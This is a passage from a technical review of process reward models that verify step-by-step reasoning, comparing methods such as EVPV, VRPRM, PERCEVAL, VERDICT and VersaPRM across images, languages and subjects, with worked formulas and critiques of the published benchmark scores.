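Here τ is a written verification, E₊ is the average over solutions without errors, and E₋ is the average over solutions with errors. Raising w from 1 to 10 lifted the smaller verifier's macro F1 from 56.7 to 60.3. The size of the model that answers the questions mattered less. The same verifier scored 58.6 with a 2-billion-parameter model answering, 60.7 with 8 billion and 60.3 with 30 billion.

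The larger verifier also generated questions on only 22% of correct steps and 20% of incorrect ones. Many errors don't involve the image, but *Grounding the Score* found that misreading it was the main source of errors in VisualProcessBench, so the verifier probably omits questions on many steps where the answers would have helped.

### Checking the premises once per image

Asking about individual steps takes a lot of compute when each problem has eight or more solutions. Explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), the method in *Grounding the Score*, collects the evidence once and reuses it for every solution.

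Alongside each step, the generator must state the visual fact the step relies on, or "null" if there is none. These statements form a checklist of M claims. Separately, a 7-billion-parameter model reads the image and the question and lists what it finds as constraints. The constraints cover numbers, relations such as "perpendicular", and the parts of a figure, and each has a confidence between 0 and 1.

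A program then gives each claim a support score pⱼ. A number gets the confidence of the matching constraint if the two values differ by less than 15% of the claimed value, and 0 otherwise. Relations and parts get the confidence multiplied by the share of words that the claim and the constraint have in common. A claim that the program can't parse gets 0.5. The reliability of the whole solution is the geometric mean of the support scores:

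r = exp[ (1/M) Σⱼ log(pⱼ + ε) ], with ε = 10⁻⁶

Suppose a solution relies on two lengths and a right angle. The extractor listed both lengths with confidence 0.9, but the right angle with only 0.05. The reliability is the geometric mean, (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.34, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.62. The geometric mean suits the problem because one misread fact can ruin a solution. If the third claim had been a number that contradicted the constraints, its support would have been 0 and the reliability about 0.01.

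The next step turns reliability into a gate α between 0 and 1. With the published settings,

α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

which is 0.17 for r = 0.34 and 0.98 for r = 0.9. If the PRM gives a step probability u of being correct, the step's reward is

R = 2u − 1 for a step with no visual claim, and R = α(2u − 1) for a step with one

A visual step with u = 0.95 would normally earn 0.90. In this solution it earns 0.16, close to the neutral value of 0.

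For best-of-N, the method rescales each step's reward R to u = (R + 1) ÷ 2 and takes the geometric mean over the steps. If a solution has three steps, all with u = 0.95, and only one is visual, the gate lowers the solution's score from 0.95 to 0.80. But the gate also raises low rewards. If the PRM had already caught the misreading and given the visual step u = 0.20, the gate would raise it to 0.45.

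The 15% tolerance is another weakness. A claimed length of 8 cm passes when the constraint is 9 cm, because the difference is 12.5% of 8. The method also depends on the generator accurately reporting what it used, since a step marked "null" bypasses the gate. Each solution has only one reliability value, so a single misreading discounts all the visual steps, including those based on correct readings of the figure.

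### What the extracted facts contribute

The team behind *Grounding the Score* trained its own PRM on about 19,500 solutions from VisualPRM's data, and with EVPV it reached a macro F1 of 67.5. They also attached EVPV to general models prompted to judge steps:

| Judge | Alone | With EVPV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 |
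| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 |

If the gate works as described, it can't be responsible for these gains. A step counts as correct when its reward is above 0, and the gate only multiplies rewards by a positive number, which never changes their sign. But the judges also received the extracted constraints as text, which could well change their verdicts. In the published results, however, moving the gate's threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the trained PRM's macro F1 by up to 0.7 points. By the formulas it should have had no effect, so the code may differ from the description.

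Tests that changed what the PRM received also point to the constraints:

| Evidence | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and constraints | 67.5 |
| Image and a caption | 63.4 |
| Image only | 62.1 |
| Image and shuffled constraints | 59.8 |
| Constraints only | 54.9 |
| Neither | 48.2 |

The PRM did worse with shuffled constraints than with none, so it evidently relies on their content. Words also partly replaced the image. Without it, the constraints recovered 6.7 of the 19.2 points that separate the bottom row from the top (last two rows). A PRM trained from the start without images might make better use of the constraints.

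In a further test, the team randomly altered a growing share of the fields in the constraints and left everything else unchanged. Macro F1 kept falling for every judge as the share grew, though only slightly at first. This is good evidence that accurate constraints improve verification. It also means a poor extractor can make a verifier worse than it would be with the image alone.

The best-of-eight results are less convincing. Averaged over six benchmarks, the PRM with EVPV beat VisualPRM's published results by 1.3 points with InternVL2.5-8B as the generator, 1.0 with the 26B model and 4.2 with the 38B. But on the vision-only version of MathVerse, where the question is inside the image and a check on visual facts should help most, it was more than 6 points behind with the two smaller generators. The published VisualPRM results also came from different sets of solutions, so sampling could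 explain part of any difference.

### Reasoning before scoring

VisualPRM scores each step with a single "+" or "−", without writing anything first. *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier to first reason in writing about the image and the complete solution, then use that reasoning to judge each step with a 0 or a 1.

Training started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and had two stages. The first used about 5,600 labelled steps with sample reasoning from a stronger model, Kimi-K2.6. A step was labelled incorrect if at most 12.5% of its Monte Carlo continuations succeeded and correct if at least 75% did, and the rest were ignored. On its own, this rule would still penalise valid opening steps in hard problems, but each label also had to match Kimi's own label, and more than half of the solutions with an incorrect step failed that check.

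The second stage was reinforcement learning on 40,000 solutions without sample reasoning. The verifier wrote 16 evaluations of each solution and received a reward for each:

reward = 0.92 × step score + 0.05 × format + 0.03 × length

The step score depends mostly on macro F1 within that solution, so approving everything earns little when some steps are wrong.

| Verifier | Macro F1 | Macro F1 without written reasoning |
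|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.5 | – |
| After the first stage | 66.8 | 61.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.2 | 65.5 |

Written reasoning adds 3.7 points to the final model's score and raises the time per solution from 0.55 to 2.1 seconds. Chen and colleagues don't break the gain down by type of error, so it could equally come from better logic or from a closer look at the image.

They credit reinforcement learning with an 8-point gain, because further supervised training on the same 40,000 solutions lowered the score to 61.2. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the supervised version trained on about 13,500 conversations that contained no reasoning, which may have damaged the habit the first stage had taught.

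In best-of-eight selection, VRPRM raised InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 36.9% to 58.7%, while VisualPRM raised it to only 43.0%. A likely reason is that VRPRM's base model is much better at the problems than the generator. On MathVista, VRPRM's choices were right 78.7% of the time. In the merging experiments by Ji and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B, a close relative of VRPRM's base model, solved 75.0% of MathVista without help. A verifier that can solve the problem itself can look for a solution with the same answer. This is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the verifier can find a misreading in the work of a generator as strong as itself.

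### A verifier for perception alone

PERCEVAL checks only a solution's statements about the image. It goes through them one by one and returns the exact words of any that are false. In the rectangle solution, it should return "the length is 6 cm" and ignore the arithmetic, so it would not catch a perimeter divided by 2 instead of 4.

In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained PERCEVAL on answers from Qwen2.5-VL models, mostly to questions about finding small objects in large photographs. A stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the false statements in those answers, and PERCEVAL learned to reproduce the marks.

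Its first use is in reinforcement learning. The usual method samples several answers to a question and gives each an advantage A, which is positive if the answer was better than the group's average. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, including those in a false statement that did no harm. Min and colleagues lowered it for the tokens that PERCEVAL had marked:

A′ = A − 0.1 × |A|

A penalty of 0.1 lowers an advantage of 1 to 0.9 and an advantage of −1 to −1.1. On V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details, this raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 80.1% to 83.3%, a difference of six questions. With a penalty of 0.3, accuracy fell to 78.5%, worse than with no penalty. Min and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty punishes too many harmless words inside the marked statements.

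The second use is during generation. When PERCEVAL finds a false statement, the system deletes that statement and everything after it, and the generator continues from the remaining text. With up to 16 rounds, accuracy on V* reached 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote over 16 answers, a difference of seven questions. On BLINK, a much larger set of perception tasks, the lead was only 1.0 point (49.5% to 48.4%).

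Voting stopped improving after eight answers. If a generator usually misreads a detail in the same way, more samples only make the wrong majority larger, but a separate check can catch the error.

### Panels of judges

*VERDICT* needs no training. It uses three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as judges: one visual, one logical, and one that checks whether a step stays on the question. Each judge scores every step from 0 to 1, and *VERDICT* treats disagreement among them as a warning.

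If ŝᵢ is the original score from judge i, its adjusted score sᵢ satisfies

sᵢ = (average adjusted score of the other two + λᵢ ŝᵢ) ÷ (1 + λᵢ)

so every judge moves towards the others, but less so if λᵢ is large. The settings are 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical one and 0.8 for the third. A step passes if the mean adjusted score is above 0.6 and the scores lie, on average, less than 0.1 from that mean.

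The misread rectangle might get 0.3 from the visual judge and 0.9 from the other two. The adjusted scores are then 0.48, 0.76 and 0.74. Their mean, 0.66, is high enough, but they differ from it by 0.12 on average, so the step fails. Three scores of 0.7 would pass, whereas simple averaging gives 0.7 in both cases.

At each step, the generator offered three candidates and the panel chose one. Average accuracy on six visual reasoning benchmarks rose from 66.3% to 70.2%. Choosing by the plain average of the same scores gave 68.7%, so the treatment of disagreement accounts for 1.5 points of the gain. The procedure takes 3.8 times as long as using the generator alone.

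There are reasons for caution about the size of these gains. On 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning, lowering the filter's cut-off from 0.6 to almost zero raised accuracy from 59.0% to 68.7%, so the filter seems to have reduced accuracy there. An earlier paper by the same team, *A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification*, reported a gain of 22.2 points on CV-Bench-2D, where accuracy without verification was 49.3%. *VERDICT* reports 74.3% without verification on the same benchmark, and a gain of 5.0 points.

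The panel also has no independent source of visual evidence. The judges and the generator are the same model, so they are likely to misread the same figures. And the visual judge is shown the step it has to check, so it gets the kind of leading question that TIM-PRM was designed to avoid.

### Scores that report their own reliability

A PRM score of 0.8 might rest on clear evidence or be little more than a guess. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents BetaPRM, which adds a second number to tell these cases apart.

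It uses the fact that VisualPRM's training data record how many of 16 continuations succeeded. An ordinary PRM trained on soft labels treats 12 successes as a target of 0.75, although the true success rate could easily be 0.6 or 0.85. BetaPRM instead predicts a range of plausible success rates, described by a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration κ. Training maximises the probability that this distribution gives to the observed count. A further term in the loss penalises a high κ when μ is far from the observed rate. The uncertainty of a score is

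σ = √[ μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1) ]

For μ = 0.8, σ is 0.18 when κ is 4 and 0.04 when κ is 99.

To choose among 16 solutions, Li and colleagues averaged μ over each solution's steps and subtracted a penalty for the share of steps with a high σ. They trained verifiers from four base models. These verifiers raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.3 to 3.4 points compared with ordinary PRMs trained from the same models.

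They also used σ to decide how much to sample. If the best solution so far is clearly ahead even after allowing for uncertainty, the search stops. Otherwise, it cuts another promising solution off at a weak or uncertain step and samples new continuations from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions, and accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher.

On VisualProcessBench, however, BetaPRM scored about the same as the ordinary PRMs, 61.0 to 62.9 compared with 60.7 to 62.2. That is understandable, because κ describes how predictable the outcome is, not whether either model read the image correctly. If BetaPRM misreads a label the same way the generator did, it can give the step a high score and a high concentration.

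BayesianPRM, described in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), deals with another source of error, which is that a PRM's scores will be too high when a weaker generator uses it. This happens because the PRM learns how often the model that wrote its training continuations succeeds. The paper reports this bias in a PRM tested on continuations from InternVL2.5-2B, and the bias was larger on problems unlike the training data.

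Their method makes several reward predictions for each step and averages them with weights

weight of prediction m ∝ exp(ℓₘ ÷ β₁ − rₘ ÷ β₂)

where rₘ is the predicted reward and ℓₘ measures how well that predictor explains the success counts. For new steps, which have no counts, a small network estimates the first part. The second part favours low predictions. Suppose three equally reliable predictions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their plain average is 0.73, but with β₂ set to 0.5 for illustration, the weighted average is 0.67. This corrects for optimism about the generator, and would lower the score of a correct reading as readily as that of a misreading.

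### Comparing the published scores

VisualPRM has a macro F1 of 62.0 on VisualProcessBench in its own paper and 55.9 in the paper by Kuang and colleagues. One known difference is that the VisualPRM paper excluded steps that humans labeled "neutral", while Kuang and colleagues counted them as correct.

The benchmark has about 2,700 neutral steps, a tenth of the total. A verifier that catches 60% of incorrect steps and wrongly rejects 33% of correct ones would have a macro F1 of 62. Counting the neutral steps as correct would lower that score to 60 if the verifier rejected half of them and to 56 if it rejected all of them. The neutral steps could therefore explain the whole gap only if VisualPRM rejected nearly all of them.

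The cut-off for calling a step correct may be another cause. VisualPRM scored 62.2 when Chen and colleagues reran it with its official cut-off of 0.85 and left out the neutral steps. Kuang and colleagues don't give the cut-off they used. Their results table also mixes the two ways of counting, because the scores for GPT-4o and many other general models come from VisualPRM's paper. Mixing them makes TIM-PRM's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 61.7 to 60.5, hard to interpret.

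Scores for prompted models also vary between papers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 60.5 in VisualPRM's paper and 57.2 in *Grounding the Score*, while GPT-4o-mini scores 57.9 and 53.6. Different prompts are a likely reason. Li and colleagues call their overall score micro-F1, which equals accuracy when there are two classes. Approving every step would then score 68, higher than any PRM they tested, so they probably meant macro-F1.

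With those reservations, these are the most recent results:

| Verifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| VRPRM | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with EVPV | 68.6 |
| PRM with EVPV | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 67.1 |
| Athena-PRM | 65.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision, prompted | 62.8 |
| VisualPRM, rerun by Chen and colleagues | 62.2 |
| TIM-PRM, neutral steps counted as correct | 61.7 |
| PRM from Ong and colleagues | 58.6 |

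A verifier that caught 63% of the errors and wrongly rejected 23% of the correct steps would score about 69, so even the best result leaves many errors undetected. Some of the remaining gap may come from the benchmark itself, since Kuang and colleagues found wrong human labels during their inspection.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest general model in the table, dates from 2025 and is far behind the current frontier, but newer models still have trouble with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but were built from ones that some model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

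## Language, image and subject gaps compared

A verifier can miss an error in a legal argument written in plain English because it lacks legal knowledge. Most PRMs are trained on mathematics, where redoing a calculation is often enough to check it. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much math-trained PRMs help in other subjects, then trained one PRM on 14 subjects.

### Mathematics PRMs in other subjects

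The test questions come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Zeng and colleagues took 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects, dropped 41 duplicates and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write the solutions. They then used weighted majority voting over 16 solutions, in which each solution's vote is weighted by its lowest step score. If three solutions with the answer B score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and one with the answer C scores 0.9, then C wins by 0.9 to 0.8, whereas B would win an ordinary vote.

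The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary vote in percent, then the points that each PRM adds to it.

| Subject | Ordinary vote | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Engineering | 51.7 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
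| Biology | 75.4 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

The first two PRMs learned only from PRM800K's mathematics labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's gain was less than one question in each of law, philosophy, history and biology. The paper's abstract reports that it gained 1.3 points in law, but the detailed results list that figure for Math-Shepherd. Outside mathematics, the mathematics PRMs with best-of-N did no better than an ordinary vote, even in subjects such as physics.

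The amount of calculation in a subject explains only part of this pattern. Engineering involves a lot of calculation, but the five mathematics PRMs in the study changed accuracy there by −1.0 to +1.5 points, compared with gains of 2.3 to 3.3 points in physics.

### What training on more subjects added

VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K trained further on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects. The same generator wrote the solutions, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B looked for the first bad step in each. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of Llama-3.1-70B's approvals and 70% of its rejections.

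The labelling model relied heavily on being given the correct answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. Without them, agreement on the approved solutions fell from 83% to 7%. The team removed both at once, so the effect of each is unknown, but a model with weak legal knowledge would have little else to judge steps by.

A lack of subject knowledge in LlamaPRM800K can't explain all of VersaPRM's advantage over it. VersaPRM's gain over voting was larger than LlamaPRM800K's by 3.5 points in mathematics, 3.0 in the four subjects closest to mathematics and 2.5 in the other nine. If the extra training had mainly supplied knowledge, mathematics should have benefited least. Law is the clearest exception to this pattern, with a difference of 7.0 points. VersaPRM probably also benefited from training on the test's question format and on solutions from the same generator used in the test.

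Training on a random mix of subjects gave better results, both in mathematics and in other subjects, than training on an equal number of mathematics examples from the same source. A version of VersaPRM built on a specialised mathematics model did worse than the one built on Llama. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the mathematics model's limited general knowledge, which the new labels evidently didn't make up for.

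*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares PRMs and ORMs on the same 14 subjects. The ordinary PRM beat the ordinary ORM in mathematics but only tied with it across the subjects. An ORM that writes a critique before scoring did best overall.

Their first reason is the length of solutions. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and rejecting any step means rejecting the whole solution. It would then accept 77% of fully correct five-step solutions, but only 36% of fully correct 20-step solutions. PRMs also did badly on solutions that recover from an early mistake. The second reason is label noise. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of PRM800K's labels, the ordinary PRM's judgments became much worse.

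Solution length does not convincingly explain the differences between subjects, at least for ordinary PRMs. The correlation between a subject's average number of steps and the PRM's gain over voting was only −0.06. For PRMs that write critiques, it was −0.61, and filtering had removed many long solutions from their training data.

Training on a single subject also reduced the critique-writing verifiers' performance only a little, while it reduced the ordinary verifiers' performance a lot. The critique-writing verifiers were clearly ahead on medical and legal benchmarks too. Perhaps writing a critique helps a verifier use the subject knowledge already in its base model.

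### From mathematics to code

Programming is a case where mathematics labels transfer well. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained two PRMs from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B. One learned from a filtered combination of PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, the other from programming problems with steps that language models had written and labelled. Each PRM then chose among eight programs. These are the average accuracies over four programming benchmarks, in percent:

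| Generator | No verifier | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM scored higher in 8 of the 12 comparisons, lower in 2 and the same in 2. Many of the differences are small. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, its leads over the code PRM are three to six problems. The labels may also differ in quality, since people labelled PRM800K and the team filtered the mathematics data by requiring several models to agree. The experiment does show that a PRM can judge programs well without any step labels from programming.

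Chen and colleagues also looked for a common pattern in what the PRMs select. They represented each solution by how strongly it activates each weight of a reference model, then measured the similarity between mathematics and programming solutions.

| Mathematics solutions | Programming solutions | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 26.75 |
| Selected by PRM | All | 29.07 |
| All | Selected by PRM | 29.42 |
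| Selected by PRM | Selected by PRM | 30.95 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs give higher scores to solutions with similar underlying reasoning patterns, citing a high-scoring solution that reconsiders its own work. This tendency would help a verifier when good reasoning takes a familiar form but hurt it when a correct argument looks unusual.

The measurements don't establish this, however. Selection on one side alone raises similarity by 2.3 or 2.7 points, and selection on both sides raises it by 4.2, less than the sum of the two. If selection favored one shared pattern, the combined increase should exceed that sum. Similarity could also rise simply because correct solutions resemble each other more than incorrect ones do. Comparing the selected solutions with randomly chosen correct ones would test that explanation.

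### Four things that can change

When someone moves a verifier to a new kind of problem, at least four things can change:

| What changes | Example | Gap it may mainly explain |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A step calls the square *mraba* | Language |
| Access to the premises | The length of 9 cm appears only in the drawing | Images |
| Knowledge needed to recognise an error | A step treats a spoken agreement to sell a house as binding | Subjects |
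| Strength of the generator | Only one solution in 50 is correct | Language |

The last column is a hypothesis. If it is right, the three gaps need different remedies, and more English step labels would do little to close any of them. A translation would help with a problem in Swahili, a reliable description would help with a drawing, and a passage from the relevant statute might help with a legal question.

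The language results are fairly consistent with the idea that changing the language changes only a problem's wording, provided the base model can read it. Wang and colleagues found that English-trained PRMs nearly matched PRMs trained in the test language on competition problems. On the MCLM benchmark, verifiers helped about as much in several lower-resource languages as in English when the problems were equally difficult.

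In Swahili word problems, a language gap can also limit access to the premises. If a verifier can't interpret *mraba*, it lacks the information that the problem is about a square, even though the word is in the text, much like a text-only verifier without access to the drawing.

The hypothesis has a different problem with images. The PRMs that Ong and colleagues trained without examples of perception errors received the images and still approved every wrong description, so access to the premises is not enough to catch errors about them. In *TIM-PRM*'s sample, a third of VisualPRM's mistakes were rejections of valid first steps. These rejections probably come from noisy training labels, which none of the four factors covers.

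Label quality affects the other comparisons too. Machine translation garbled some of the German and Swahili steps, and only about three quarters of VersaPRM's training solutions have correct labels. Comparing a transferred verifier with one trained on the target is therefore partly a comparison of their training labels.

### Is knowledge the obstacle in other subjects?

MMMU is a useful test because its questions have images but cover many university subjects. For five of the six generators that Wang and colleagues tested, VisualPRM improved on a single solution by less on MMMU than it did on average across the five visual mathematics benchmarks. Ong and colleagues likewise suggest that choosing among several solutions may help little when a task depends on specialised knowledge.

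Most of the difference disappears when majority voting is the baseline. The paper has voting results for two generators, each with eight solutions:

| Generator and baseline | Gain on visual mathematics | Gain on MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, one solution | +9.5 | +4.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, majority vote | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6, one solution | +7.8 | +7.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6, majority vote | +4.7 | +5.0 |

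InternVL2.5-8B gains less on MMMU than in mathematics mainly because voting helps much less there. With 128 solutions, VisualPRM's lead over voting for InternVL2.5-8B is 1.1 points on MMMU and 3.7 in mathematics, but for MiniCPM-V2.6 it is 6.1 on MMMU and 5.1 in mathematics. These results give little evidence that VisualPRM is much worse at judging solutions in other subjects.

VisualPRM judges steps slightly worse on MMMU, where its macro F1 is 58.5, than on the other sources in VisualProcessBench, where it ranges from 61.0 to 62.7. Chen and colleagues reran VisualPRM and also found that it scored lowest on MMMU. But MMMU supplies only 267 of the benchmark's 2,866 solutions, and its mix of correct and incorrect steps may differ from that of the other sources.

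The results on GPQA Diamond's science questions contradict the simple version of the hypothesis. Averaged over six generators, VisualPRM added 5.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.3 on MATH-500. Both gains are measured against a single solution, so voting alone might account for a different share of each. VisualPRM's training data also included science questions, though most were probably easier than GPQA's.

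The evidence from code, GPQA and VersaPRM makes more sense if the base model's knowledge matters more than the subject of the step labels. Qwen2.5-72B can already program, so mathematics labels are enough to train it to evaluate programs well. A specialised mathematics model has less knowledge of law, and labels from 14 subjects don't fully make up for that. This explanation also fits the language results, where English labels worked in German but not on Swahili word problems. It fits the image results less well, because the wrong labels can make a PRM miss errors that its base model could detect.

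A direct test would be to give a mathematics PRM the same law solutions twice, once with the relevant legal rule and once without. If its judgments improved greatly with the rule, the main obstacle would be missing knowledge. If they didn't, it would be the form of the argument.

### Measuring gains against the available headroom

The three gaps cannot be reliably ranked by the size of the published gains, because the studies made different comparisons and used different generators and problems of different difficulty. PRM-multi raised average accuracy on MATH500 by 19.6 points with the Llama generator, but that figure compares 64 solutions with one. VisualPRM raised InternVL2.5-8B's average by 8.4 points, comparing eight solutions with one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM added 1.0 point across the MMLU-Pro subjects, in a comparison of two ways of counting the votes of 16 solutions.

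A fairer measure is the share of headroom recovered:

share = (B − S) ÷ (A − S)

B is best-of-N accuracy, S is the average accuracy of a single sampled solution, and A is the percentage of problems where at least one of the N solutions is right. Choosing a solution at random scores 0 on average, and a perfect verifier scores 1.

Suppose a generator's solutions in Swahili are right 40% of the time, at least one of its eight solutions is right on 70% of the problems, and the verifier's choice is right on 52%. The verifier gains 12 of a possible 30 points, or 0.40 of the headroom. If the corresponding figures in English are 80%, 90% and 86%, the verifier gains only 6 points, but that is 0.60 of the 10 points possible, so it is doing better in English.

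Multiple-choice questions distort this measure because lucky guesses raise A. With four options, eight random guesses include the right one 90% of the time. With ten options, 16 guesses include it 81% of the time. A good PRM should reject a solution that reaches the right letter through bad reasoning, but this lowers its share of the headroom. The problem is likely to be worse in law than in mathematics, since the generator in Zeng and colleagues' study was often wrong in law.

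Few papers report all three numbers. The papers on PRM-multi and VisualPRM give S and B but not A. Zeng and colleagues' tables include only ordinary and weighted voting results, and Chen and colleagues call A an upper bound but leave it out of their results on code. Zhang and colleagues report A, so the same calculation is possible with majority voting in place of S. Their PRM recovered (67.6 − 66.2) ÷ (74.7 − 66.2), or 16%, of the headroom above voting.

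For the subject gap, researchers could calculate the missing numbers without generating new solutions. Zeng and colleagues released their 128 solutions per question, and Lee and colleagues released solutions from several other generators along with their trained verifiers. Counting the correct answers would give both S and A for each subject.

### Visual exam questions in many languages

School exams can combine all three gaps. EXAMS-V contains exam questions in 13 languages and 20 subjects, each presented as a single image that includes the text and any diagrams. It serves as development data for the multimodal reasoning task at ImageCLEF, an annual competition in image analysis. *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Baxevanakis and Yang, 2026) reports a rare test of a step verifier on such questions, using the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Ong and colleagues on 4,651 questions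 in 11 languages.

Baxevanakis and Yang first used the PRM to choose among eight solutions when no more than four agreed on an answer. It scored each solution as a whole, not step by step. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the generator, accuracy went from 65.6% under majority voting to 66.1% with the PRM. With the newer Qwen3.5-4B, it went from 81.5% to 81.4%. Neither change is distinguishable from chance.

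Accuracy was 41.7% on the questions where the solutions disagreed, which left room for improvement. This is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though the paper describes it as below chance. The paper also attributes the figure to the newer generator, but it seems to belong to the older one. The table it comes from implies an overall accuracy of 66%, and its counts match the older generator's results for individual languages.

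Guided search was slightly less accurate than voting on the same questions (80.7% against 81.1%) and used 8.7 times as much compute. It corrected 233 of the answers voting got wrong, but got 250 wrong that voting had got right. One reason is that the PRM gave nearly everything a high score, averaging 0.96 for image descriptions and 0.85 for reasoning steps, so the search had little basis for choosing between candidates.

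The comparison also put the PRM at a disadvantage. The solutions in the ordinary vote came from a generator that had access to the image throughout. During the search, the generator first described the image and then had to reason from its description alone, so even a perfect verifier couldn't restore a detail missing from every description.

The winning entry, also by Baxevanakis and Yang, used no trained verifier. It took a majority vote over 16 solutions and, when none of the solutions stated an answer, made the generator give one. It scored 84.1% on the 1,117 test questions. Basem and Christlein (2026), in *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, came third with 71.1% by reading the probability of each answer letter directly. They also found that adding machine-extracted text to the image lowered one model's accuracy from 68.2% to 55.4%, because the text contained broken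 formulas and jumbled lines. A verifier that relied on such text would probably lose accuracy too.

Evidence on visual questions outside mathematics comes mostly from MMMU and a few general benchmarks. *SCI-PRM* (2026) reports that there is little research on step verification in biomedicine, chemistry and earth science, where a step must agree with physical laws and experimental facts as well as follow logically. Perception errors are also hard to separate from gaps in knowledge. A model that misreads a microscope image may have failed to perceive its details or may not know what a cell looks like.

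The exam data also make it hard to compare languages. Baxevanakis and Yang don't report the PRM's results by language, and the generators' accuracy depends partly on the token limit. Qwen3.5-4B initially scored 56.2% in English, among its lowest scores in any language. Doubling the token limit raised its English score to 73.5% but left French unchanged at 92.0%, so much of the English deficit came from solutions that reached the limit before finishing.

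Polish had the lowest accuracy of any language, 57.0%. But its 100 questions appear to be the same 100 that make up the subject "Professional", since the two have identical scores in all four published comparisons. It is therefore unclear whether the generator's low accuracy is due to the language or the subject. Separating the two would require the same exam questions in several languages, with human-labeled solution steps.
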